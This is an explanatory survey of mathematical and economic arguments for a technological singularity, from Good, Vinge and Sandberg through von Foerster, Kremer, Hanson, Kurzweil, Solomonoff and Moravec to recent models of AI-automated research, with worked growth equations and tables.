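# Combining the arguments for a technological singularity: shared premises, conflicts and unified models

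## What singularity arguments claim

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, or the intelligence of machines, improves so fast that life before it is a poor guide to life after it. Writers have come to the idea by considering the long-run acceleration of the world economy, the falling cost of computing, the improvement of algorithms, and the prospect of machines that design more intelligent machines. A singularity argument is any argument that concludes that technology or intelligence will enter runaway growth. The name does not imply that anything becomes infinite, although some of the mathematics contains infinities, which has caused much confusion.

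A person can accept the argument from cheaper computers and reject the one from self-designing machines, although people often treat the singularity arguments as one. Whether the arguments fit together in a single model depends on what each claims, and the famous founding texts are not entirely clear about this.

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary of John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his fellow mathematician about the ever faster progress of technology, which appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", a point past which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam described the conversation in a single sentence. He proposed no mechanism, gave no date and did not mention thinking machines, and he did not make clear which of the two men chose the word.

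Seven years later, the statistician Irving John Good proposed a mechanism. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Ord (2026) observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the repetition is implicit, with the first machine building a second, the second building a third, and so on. Good's premises don't specify how much better each machine is than the last or how long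 it takes to build. If the gains shrink quickly enough, the sequence stalls. Most later models are attempts to specify those two quantities.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity". His list of publications, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, dates its first appearance in his published work to a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*, but the text people cite is his paper for a NASA symposium ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. In it, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. Good, whom the paper quotes, had thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century. Vinge listed four routes: intelligent computers,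 large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three routes and the forecast all depend on better hardware. Vinge also wrote that if people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, hardware progress would level off and runaway growth in intelligence would never start.

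Vinge's paper makes one claim about speed and another about knowledge. The first is that more intelligent minds would drive faster progress, including the creation of still more intelligent minds on a shorter time scale. The second is that the singularity is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", so nobody before it can say much about what comes after. Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity, and thought that von Neumann had only ordinary technical progress in mind.

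Current usage is more modest. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that packs years of advances into months or less. The paper's contributors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Its definition requires only systems that are good enough at AI research, not a machine that outdoes every human at everything. AI companies already use AI to write most of their code.

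### Nine meanings of one word

By 2010 "singularity" had collected so many senses that some critics wanted to drop it. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, sorted the literature of the time into nine:

- Accelerating change, as in Ray Kurzweil and John Smart: technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it.
- Self-improving technology, as in Gary Flake: better technology speeds up the development of the next technology.
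- Intelligence explosion, as in Good and Eliezer Yudkowsky: smarter systems improve themselves and become smarter again.
- Emergence of superintelligence, the usage of the Singularity Institute: minds smarter than human ones come into being.
- Prediction horizon, as in Vinge: present-day people cannot foresee what follows.
- Phase transition, as in Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin and Francis Heylighen: society or life shifts to a new form of organisation.
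- Complexity disaster, as in Didier Sornette and Geoffrey West: growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes.
- Inflexion point, as in Theodore Modis: growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when acceleration turns into deceleration.
- Infinite progress: the rate of progress in some field reaches infinity in finite time. Sandberg found few people, if any, who thought this plausible.

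Yudkowsky's shorter scheme, recorded on LessWrong, has three schools of thought about the singularity. The word "singularity" never acquired one agreed meaning, and according to AISafety.info, AI alignment researchers now rarely use it.

Accelerating change, self-improving technology, the intelligence explosion and the complexity disaster all concern the growth of some capability. Infinite progress is the extreme case of such growth, and Sandberg counts the inflexion point as partly about growth too. Superintelligence, a prediction horizon or a phase transition can come about without acceleration. If machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year while human intelligence stays constant, machines spend a long time far below the human range, cross it quickly because it is narrow, and then surpass it. A prediction horizon does not even require growth, since a market in which prices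 respond to supply and demand can become too chaotic to forecast without it. Sandberg gives the origins of multicellular life and of societies as examples of phase transitions, and remarks that the concept stays largely qualitative until someone models the parts that reorganise.

Growth claims are easier to combine than claims about unpredictability because each involves a rising quantity and a cause that sets its pace, and the quantity in one claim can be the cause in another. For example, faster chips allow more AI research, which yields better algorithms, which may help to design faster chips. Such a chain is a feedback loop if it returns to its starting point, so that an improvement raises the rate of further improvement. Equations can link these loops. The claim that nobody can foresee what comes next may be true, but it provides no rate to put into an equation. Growth claims still differ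 in scope, from one machine or project to the whole economy, and in timescale, from computer time to historical time, so a joint model has to state both.

Sandberg's survey covered many models of growth in populations, cities, economies and computer industries, but concluded that there was a "notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". Sandberg called this perhaps the most important problem in the field and also the hardest, because a model seems to require some understanding of what superhuman minds are like, or at least of the limits on what they can do and how fast they improve.

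Economists have since filled part of the gap. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a condition for runaway growth in a network of research sectors that raise one another's productivity. Ord's reservation is that such work usually focuses on efficiency (how much work an AI system does per unit of physical computing capacity) more than capability (which tasks it can do at all). Models of this kind describe an explosion in the amount of machine labour. Ord accepts this as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also spend effort on becoming more intelligent, but there is still no model of intelligence of the kind Sandberg found lacking.

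### The growth equation

Most of the quantitative arguments rest on one short equation. Let A stand for whatever is growing, such as a population or the efficiency of software:

dA/dt = k · Aᵖ

The left side is the rate at which A changes. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent p sets how strongly the current level of A feeds back into its growth. At p = 0 there is no feedback, and A gains the same amount every year. At p = 1 it gains the same percentage every year, like money at compound interest. Values in between give growth faster than linear but slower than exponential. Above 1, the percentage rate itself keeps rising. This is superexponential growth, and in this equation it always takes the form called hyperbolic.

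The table starts each case at A = 1 with k = 0.1 per year, so that all three begin at the same speed.

| Years | p = 0 (linear) | p = 1 (exponential) | p = 2 (hyperbolic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 1.80 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 10.0 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 2.00 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.72 | no finite value |

For the first five years an observer could easily mistake one curve for another. The hyperbola then runs out of time, and a few lines of algebra give the date. With p = 2 the equation is dA/dt = kA². Dividing by A² and collecting the terms gives dA/A² = k dt. Summing both sides from the start, where A has the value A₀, up to time t gives 1/A₀ − 1/A = kt, and solving for A gives

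A = A₀ / (1 − kA₀t)

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(kA₀) = 1/(0.1 × 1) = 10 years. Doubling times give the same result without calculus. The first doubling takes 5 years, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25. Each takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take 10 years in total. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes 6.9 years, so A stays finite at every date.

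Any p above 1 produces an end date, though it may be distant. With the same k and the same starting point, the end date is 20 years away if p = 1.5 and 100 years away if p = 1.1. Sandberg's firmest conclusion in 2010 was that even small increasing returns in a growth model can produce radical growth. The figures above are consistent with this, but they also show that the effect of small increasing returns may take a long time to appear. The end date also depends partly on the choice of a power law, since Ord gives other equations in which growth stays superexponential forever but never reaches infinity at a finite date.

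### What a mathematical singularity means

The end date of a hyperbola is a mathematical singularity, a point in finite time at which a quantity in the model reaches infinity. Some economists have rejected such models for this reason. Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, whose work Sandberg discusses, required that knowledge never become infinite in finite time and never have started from zero at a finite date in the past. Only p = 1 meets both conditions, so they concluded that knowledge must grow exponentially.

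Sandberg answered that nobody should expect a highly simplified model to hold for all time. Theories of gravity also contain singularities, and physicists keep using them, treating the infinities as signs of where the theory stops applying. Likewise, a growth model that predicts infinite growth at a finite date can fit the past and the near future well, then fail when some neglected factor becomes important. Ord doubts that anyone working on intelligence explosions believes growth will actually become infinite. Chan and colleagues explain that it cannot, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and physical hardware can only run so fast. They also caution that economists have checked these equations against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates that an intelligence explosion would involve.

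Such a model has already failed for world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to population growth in a paper whose title set doomsday for Friday 13 November 2026. According to Sandberg, growth stopped following the curve around 1970.

The usefulness of a hyperbolic model therefore depends on where reality departs from it. If some physical limit stops A at 1,000 in the last column of the table, the model fails only in the last four days of its ten years, after correctly predicting a thousandfold rise. If the limit is 3, the model fails before the end of the seventh year, and the steep rise never happens. The equation is the same in both cases and contains no information about the limit.

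### Returns to research

When the growing quantity is a technology, the usual account of what determines p comes from the economist Charles Jones, whose 1995 growth model has two parameters for the difficulty of research.

The first, λ (lambda), describes how progress responds to more research done at the same time. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate work and get in each other's way. The second, β (beta), describes how quickly improvements become harder to find as the technology advances. At β = 1, every doubling of the technology halves the percentage improvement the same team achieves in a year.

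Dividing λ by β gives the returns to research, r, which is the number of times a technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Ho and Whitfill (2025) give a software example in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. If doubling the research input doubles the software's efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples the efficiency, r is 2.

With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above zero rules out exponential or faster growth. This can change if AI systems do all the research on AI software, even if the stock of compute stays fixed. Doubling the software's efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same machines can run. The larger workforce multiplies the pace of progress by 2 to the power λ, while the harder problems divide it by 2 to the power β. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the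 last, and the result could be a software intelligence explosion, driven by better algorithms without any new hardware. If r equals 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, progress slows. In the growth equation, p equals 1 + λ − β, so "r above 1" and "p above 1" are the same condition.

Chan and colleagues work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI research. A doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace by about 2.64 through the extra researchers and by about 0.50 through the harder problems. The net factor is 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is more than ten times as fast after nine doublings, or roughly 17 months. If the series continued forever, it would reach a mathematical singularity at about 19 months, but Chan and colleagues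 stop at the tenfold mark.

The estimates behind this example are very uncertain, and the value of λ is odd. Jones's model, as Ord presents it, caps λ at 1 because it assumes that extra researchers get in each other's way. A value of 1.40 means that they make each other more productive. Reducing λ to 1 without changing β would lower r to 0.99 and end the acceleration. Refitting the model to the data would probably change β too, so 0.99 is no better an estimate than the original, but it shows that a modest change in the parameters can turn a runaway into a slowdown in this model.

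## Arguments from long-run acceleration and faster computers

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a hyperbolic curve of population growth. The date at which the curve reaches infinity has now passed, and the curve offers one long test of hyperbolic growth. Economists later explained it by a feedback loop between people and ideas. Computer scientists then described a similar loop in which faster computers take the place of larger populations.

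### The curve that ended in November 2026

Von Foerster and his colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, were engineers, not demographers. Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations, because individuals compete for food and space. The three engineers argued that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population may be better at keeping its members alive. They let the percentage growth rate rise with some power of population, and fitted the result to 24 estimates covering about 2,000 years. The best fit was almost exactly the p = 2 case of the growth equation. In round numbers it is

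N = 180 billion / (2026 − t)

where N is the number of people alive in year t. The end date had a margin of error of more than five years in either direction. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, explains that the exact day, 13 November, was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

Growth rates show when world population left this curve. On such a hyperbola, the yearly growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years left before the curve becomes infinite, so population would have had to grow by 1.5% in 1960, 2.2% in 1980 and 2.8% in 1990. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) gives the actual averages as 2.0% a year in the 1960s, 1.9% in the 1970s and 1.8% in the 1980s. Growth was faster than the curve required in the 1960s and slower by the 1980s, which fits Sandberg's date of about 1970 for the break.

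The population took longer to fall behind the formula, because it had been slightly ahead. In 1990 the formula gives 5.0 billion, and the real figure was 5.3 billion. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) dates the population's fall below the formula's figure to about 1993. For 2023 the formula gives 60 billion, but the actual population was 8.1 billion.

Yakovenko re-examined population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found hyperbolic growth only between about 1700 and 2000. When growth is hyperbolic, 1/N, where N is population, falls in a straight line and reaches zero on the date when population would become infinite. The line for 1700 to 2000, if extended, reaches zero in 2030, close to the 1960 forecast. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives a similar span of almost 290 years. Before 1700, population followed a much slower curve, which would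 not have reached infinity until the year 3130. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Since 2000, the decline in 1/N has slowed, and Yakovenko expects population to peak around 2030.

So an observer in 1700 with perfect data and the right kind of curve would have put the end date eleven centuries too late. The curve fit well as long as the underlying causes stayed the same, but the observer could not have identified those causes from the fit.

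### Kremer's loop between people and ideas

Kremer supplied a cause. Suppose that total output is

Y = A · N^α

where A is the level of technology and N is population. The exponent α is below 1 because the amount of land does not change, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Output per person is then A · N^(α−1). Kremer adds an assumption from Thomas Malthus: population grows when income per person is above some level ȳ and shrinks when it is below, so income keeps returning to ȳ. Setting output per person equal to ȳ gives

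N = (A / ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

The quantity 1 − α is land's share of output, which Kremer generously puts at a third. At that value, population rises with the cube of technology, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

The other half of the loop runs from people to technology. An idea costs the same to invent however many people use it. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something useful, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, so technology grows at a percentage rate of g · N, where g is research productivity per person. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, and therefore

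dN/dt = [g / (1 − α)] · N²

This is von Foerster's hyperbola again, now derived from assumptions about farming, births and invention.

Kremer tested it on 37 periods beginning a million years ago. Each additional billion people was associated with a yearly growth rate about 0.52 percentage points higher, and population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Starting from the 1960 population of 3.02 billion, that slope implies a mathematical singularity in 2023. The estimates for early periods are rough, but Kremer points out that random errors in them would tend to hide the relationship, not create it. A separate test compared societies that had no contact with one another. Those with more land, and so more people at the start, had faster technological change. This result is harder to explain away, because a general tendency to speed up over time would not favour the larger societies.

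Kremer's simple model assumes that researchers never duplicate work (λ = 1) and that ideas never become harder to find (β = 0). Growth can still accelerate without these assumptions. With Jones's research equation, the growth rate of population is proportional to N raised to the power λ − (1 − α)β. Kremer looked for values that fit both the long history and modern growth, and arrived at λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6. If 1 − α is a third, the exponent is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1, the same as in the simple model. Ideas get harder to find in this version, but each improvement feeds enough additional people to keep population growth accelerating.

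He also considered whether technology might accelerate its own growth, regardless of population size. To fit the long history, every doubling of technology would have to multiply its growth rate by eight. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise nearly that much.

The same model can explain why growth stopped following the hyperbolic curve. Having children takes time, so population responds to better technology with a delay. As technological progress sped up, output began to grow faster than population, and incomes rose above ȳ. In poor societies more income means more surviving children, but in rich ones it tends to mean fewer births, partly because parents' time becomes more valuable and partly because of education. Better technology then stopped producing proportionally more inventors. In Kremer's account, this change in fertility ended hyperbolic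 growth, rather than famine or exhausted resources.

This diagnosis is the main reason an argument about farmers still comes up in discussions of AI. If machines could do the work of inventors, the number of inventors would depend on how many machines the economy could build, and rising income would no longer reduce it. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* explains that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth when capital can replace labour very effectively, because output is invested in more capital, which produces more output. The historical evidence makes such a loop plausible, but it does not show that AI will restore the link between higher output and more inventors.

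### Hanson's three eras

The economist Robin Hanson drew a different conclusion from much the same history. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), he fitted three periods of exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry, to two million years of world output. According to Sandberg, the economy doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting era, every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era, and a hyperbola fitted the data less well.

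The fit treats the move from farming to industry as unfinished, with growth still approaching the last of these figures, a doubling time of about six years. The world economy has never doubled that fast. Hanson's *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* gives an actual doubling time of about fifteen years over the past century.

On this reading, the economy's growth rate stays roughly steady within an era, then jumps about a hundredfold when a new technology changes the structure of the economy. The fitted doubling time fell by a factor of 246 with the arrival of farming and 144 with industry. Another jump of this size would make the economy double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson thought the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era within a century.

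Hanson's model allows long periods of steady growth within each era, whereas growth on a hyperbola keeps accelerating. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth over the last half-century fell well behind the long-run trend, which counts against the hyperbola but is consistent with Hanson's eras. However, Hanson has only two jumps from which to infer the size and timing of a third. His data are also not fully independent of Kremer's. Hanson (2000) takes them from the economic historian Brad De Long, who estimated output in the missing periods from population growth, using many of the same population figures as Kremer. Anyone who distrusts the ancient population estimates has reason to distrust both results.

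The three eras do not show what would start a fourth. Hanson addressed that question in a separate model, which Sandberg summarises. In it, computers at first complement skilled workers and raise the demand for them. Once machines that can replace workers become cheap enough, they do so, and the economy grows at least ten times faster, with doubling times of months. This is partly because factories can produce machines to meet demand, whereas human workers take years to grow up. The model takes the falling price of computers as given and leaves out the possibility that a faster economy would speed up technical progress.

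### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In Sandberg's account, the law of accelerating returns proposed by the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil extends the pattern beyond economics to biological evolution and technology. Each stage of an evolutionary process yields better methods, which the next stage uses, so the process speeds up. As a process becomes more effective, it also attracts more resources, which makes the rate of exponential growth itself grow exponentially. When a particular method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, reaches its limits, Kurzweil expects a new method to replace it and continue the trend.

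His equations begin with world knowledge W and the pace of technology V. Knowledge sets the pace, so V = c₁W, and the pace adds to knowledge, so dW/dt = c₂V. Putting one into the other gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then lets the resources for computation grow exponentially and multiplies the growth of knowledge by them. With the constants gathered into k and a,

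dW/dt = k · e^(at) · W

which has the solution

W = W₀ · exp[(k/a)(e^(at) − 1)]

This is a double exponential. If knowledge (W) starts out growing by 2% a year and that rate doubles every decade, it is growing by 16% a year after thirty years. The growth is faster than exponential, but W is finite at every date.

Sandberg objects to the factor e^(at), which makes computing resources grow at a fixed exponential rate whatever happens to knowledge. Kurzweil does not explain why they would. If more knowledge makes the economy richer and chips better, it should also increase the resources for computation. If those resources rise in proportion to W, the equation becomes dW/dt = k · W², which has a mathematical singularity. The most important feature of Kurzweil's result, acceleration that continues forever without reaching a singularity, therefore depends on leaving out the feedback from knowledge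 to computing resources.

The equations also treat additional computation as a direct multiplier on discovery. Sandberg mentions a conflicting pattern, Rescher's law, in which the number of first-rate scientific findings grows only with the logarithm of total investment. Exponentially growing investment would then produce major discoveries at a constant rate.

Kurzweil's historical evidence has been controversial too. Theodore Modis, a critic of the idea of an approaching singularity, collected major turning points in the history of the universe and of life from various sources. He estimated how much complexity each one added by assuming that it added more the sooner the next one followed. The best fit was an S-shaped curve with the present near its midpoint, which implied that change should soon begin to slow. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major shifts doubles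 every decade. Modis replied that the data points were not independent, and criticised both Kurzweil's method and the general assumption that technology accelerates.

The dispute shows that such lists can settle little. Recent events are better documented and seem more dramatic, so lists of turning points tend to become crowded towards the present, and Modis's way of measuring complexity counts this crowding as growth. Sandberg also warns that people choose the points that fit their expectations. One formula in his survey, by Gerald Hawkins, is based on five data points and places the end of a series of human "mindsteps" in 2053. D. J. LePoire fitted S-curves to the history of physics and put the midpoint in 1925, which would mean that physics has been slowing for a century.

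### Solomonoff's machine researchers

Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) describes a feedback loop between machine intelligence and cheaper computers that Kurzweil later left incomplete. It starts from a machine about as good as a person at solving problems in certain fields, including computer science. Training the first such machine is expensive, but copying what it has learned into a second costs very little. The copies join the research community that makes computers cheaper, and cheaper computers make more copies affordable.

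Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on machine researchers. Then

dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

In the first equation, spending buys more researchers as computers become cheaper. In the second, the percentage rate at which computers become cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers. In 1985 computing power per dollar was doubling about every four years, so Solomonoff set A = (ln 2)/4 = 0.1733.

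To solve the pair, divide the rate of change of x, which is A · c · x, by the rate of change of c, which is R · x. The x cancels and leaves dx/dc = A · c / R. Integrating from the starting point gives x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R), and putting this back into the first equation gives

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

For large c this is the p = 2 growth equation, so c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive level of spending. The date is the integral of dc / [R + A(c² − 1)/2] from 1 to infinity. Sandberg repeats the three dates in Solomonoff's paper, but they are slightly inaccurate.

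| Spending R | Years to infinity, as published | Years to infinity, by direct integration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

The errors are around a tenth of a year and do not affect the argument. At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. Cutting that budget a hundredfold makes the wait for the end date less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the loop rather than the money.

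Solomonoff considered R = 0.1 a realistic case. He guessed that hardware with the power of one human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines, equivalent to one research community, would cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would reduce this to $100 million, and $10 million would then buy a tenth of a research community each year. The community would double after 5.3 years and reach ten times its original size after 9.8 years and a hundred times after 10.9, about six weeks before the end date. Solomonoff thought the infinity at the end date was meaningless but a hundredfold increase was likely.

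Ord describes a simpler version in which machines do all the work of improving computers. Each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the researchers, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes 2 years, the series is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The sum is finite because the generation time, the time for one full turn of the loop, shrinks towards zero. The tenth doubling would take about a day and a half. No known way of making chips is nearly that fast, so the series must stop holding at some point, though computers could become hundreds of times faster before then.

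The argument depends most on the second equation, which assumes that improvements never become harder to find (λ is 1 and β is 0, as in Kremer's simple model). Ord objects that Moore's law, the regular doubling of what chips can do, has required more and more labour and capital. Solomonoff recognised the problem himself. Prices had kept falling only because engineers had moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits, and he admitted that his confidence in undiscovered technologies was a matter of faith.

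In an afterthought, however, he expected a machine with n times the capacity to be much more than n times as productive, because the parts of one large machine have complete access to each other, while two people can exchange only a small part of what they know by talking. He offered no measurement of this effect, which would have to outweigh the growing difficulty of research.

### Moravec's variants and Kurzweil's reply

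The roboticist Hans Moravec asked how much of this depends on the exact form of the loop. Sandberg sets out his equations. Let X be world knowledge, and suppose at first that computer performance V equals e^X. If a fixed number of people work without help from computers, knowledge grows at a steady rate, X = t, and performance grows exponentially. This is ordinary Moore's law. If computers do the research, then dX/dt = e^X, and performance becomes

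V = 1 / (T − t)

which is a hyperbola ending at T. If people and computers both contribute, growth looks ordinary for a long time and then runs into the same end date.

Moravec judged V = e^X far too optimistic and looked for the weakest feedback loop that still produces a mathematical singularity. Suppose the first generation of computers takes two years to design its successor. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the design times are 2, ½, 2/9, ... years, which add up to about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the design times are 2, 1, ⅔, ½, ... years. Their sum grows without limit, so the singularity never arrives.

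Two of Moravec's other equations lie on either side of the line:

- dX/dt = X(1 + log X) gives the double exponential X = exp(e^t − 1), which is finite at every date.
- dX/dt = X(1 + log² X) gives X = exp(tan t), which reaches infinity at t = π/2, or about 1.57.

At t = 1 the double exponential is ahead, at 5.6 against 4.7. At t = 1.5 it has reached 33 and the other 1.3 million. An observer at t = 1 could hardly tell from past data which of the two applied.

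In a discussion with Moravec and Vernor Vinge, Kurzweil replied that he saw little theoretical reason for knowledge to grow at a rate proportional to a power of itself greater than 1. He reasoned from networks, where the value to each user rises only with the logarithm of the number of users, n. Total value is therefore proportional to n · log n, and a growth rate of that form makes knowledge grow doubly exponentially. Metcalfe's law, a common rule of thumb, puts the total value at n², and a growth rate of that form would make knowledge infinite at a finite date.

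Ord finds this form plausible when the two factors have different sources, as in Kurzweil's example, but warns that the balance could easily be upset if any effort is duplicated or research gets harder. Kurzweil's other reason was that a finite world is unlikely to yield infinite knowledge, but this counts against a model only near its end date.

### Better chips and more chips

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Forethought, 2025) distinguishes two feedback loops that the phrase "faster hardware" covers. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA (chip design), TSMC (chip manufacturing) and ASML (manufacturing equipment). Better chips supply more compute, which runs more AI researchers, who design still better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories, which produce more chips of whatever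 design is available.

The technology loop consists of cognitive work and depends on a supply of new ideas. Forethought estimates that returns to research are well above 1 here, even after allowing for the physical limits that the current approach to chips is nearing. The production loop can run without new ideas, but it needs robots that can do construction and factory work. If doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build in a given time, growth is exponential, and any improvement in the robots makes it faster than exponential. Scarce raw materials slow growth, although innovation has so far more than made up for the scarcity. Forethought's very rough judgement is that the technology loop has a 65% chance of sustaining accelerating progress on its own and the production loop has an 80% chance, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

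The loops also depend on each other. A new chip design adds no compute until a factory makes it, and Ord notes practical limits to how quickly a new generation of chips can go into production, especially if it needs a new manufacturing method.

In Solomonoff's equations, computing power per dollar, x, responds to research, but spending, R, stays constant however productive the machines become. Sandberg's criticism of Kurzweil also applies here, though less strongly. If machine researchers earned money that paid for more machines, R would rise along with c and the end date would come sooner.

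The arguments differ in what they require of AI, and in whether they treat computing power as a source of intelligence.

| Argument | Does it need human-level AI? | Does faster hardware yield intelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster's curve | No | Hardware plays no part |
| Kremer | No, people do the inventing | Hardware plays no part |
| Hanson's eras | No, and the cause of a new era is left open | Hardware plays no part |
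| Kurzweil's law | No | More computation directly speeds up the growth of knowledge |
| Solomonoff | Yes, at least in computer science, before the loop starts | No, hardware only multiplies an intelligence that already exists |
| Moravec | It needs machines that can do research | Yes, in the equations where computers drive knowledge |
| Chip technology loop | It needs AI that can replace chip researchers | It must yield more or better AI researchers |
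| Chip production loop | It needs the same, and capable robots | It must yield more or better AI workers |

Forethought acknowledges that both chip loops weaken if more compute does not produce more intelligence. Solomonoff treated compute and intelligence separately from the beginning. His machine researchers could not exist until someone found a general theory of problem solving, which he considered the critical bottleneck. He forecast the price of hardware forty years ahead, but estimated that finding the theory could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years.

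## The argument from algorithmic progress

Solomonoff's machine researchers grow in number because computers get cheaper, but better algorithms can also make it possible to run more of them on existing computers. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers, or the same number at twice the speed, and it can be put to use almost immediately.

Even the starting workforce could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. They treat 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day, because models produced that many on average in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

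The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts will cost about as much to run as today's systems. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson caution in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the first such systems might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million of them would do the work of a few thousand people. Better algorithms would then bring the cost down.

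### Deriving the condition r > 1

Jones's equation for the production of ideas is

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

Here A is software efficiency, E is research effort, θ is a constant, and λ and β are the parameters introduced earlier. The left side is the percentage growth rate of A.

While people do the research, E depends on how many of them companies hire. In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the research group supposes instead that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of compute C. Effort then equals compute times software efficiency, E = C · A, and the equation becomes

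(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Since θ and C are constant, the growth rate rises with A only if λ is larger than β, that is, only if r = λ/β is above 1. A company with twice the compute would progress faster at every level of A, but its growth rate would still rise with A only if r is above 1.

Forethought's toy example illustrates the threshold. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can now run two researchers. Suppose each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. Two researchers need 3 months to write the next 6 papers, and four researchers need 4.5 months to write the 18 after that, so progress slows down. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into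 8 months. Research gets harder in both cases, but r is 0.63 in the first and 1.71 in the second.

Setting E = C · A requires three strong assumptions. The first is that AI can do every research task, because a task that only people can do would keep effort from growing in proportion to A. The second is that thinking is the only input to research, although experiments also need compute. The third is that A measures how efficiently AI systems run. Most data instead cover how efficiently they are trained, and gains in training efficiency yield more capable researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues keep the equation for training efficiency by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to these gains in capability, which they call potentially questionable.

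### An illustration with a date

If g₀ is the growth rate at the start, the solution of the equation is

A = A₀ / [1 − (λ − β) · g₀ · t]^(1/(λ−β))

For λ above β, this reaches infinity at t = 1/[(λ − β) · g₀]. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) works through the case λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, with efficiency initially growing at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months. That rate is (ln 2)/4.5 = 0.154 per month, so the mathematical singularity comes after 1/(0.39 × 0.154), or about 16.7 months.

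| Months after full automation | Efficiency at a steady pace | Efficiency with the feedback loop | Pace compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 6.3 | 26 | 3.6 |
| 15 | 10 | 380 | 10 |
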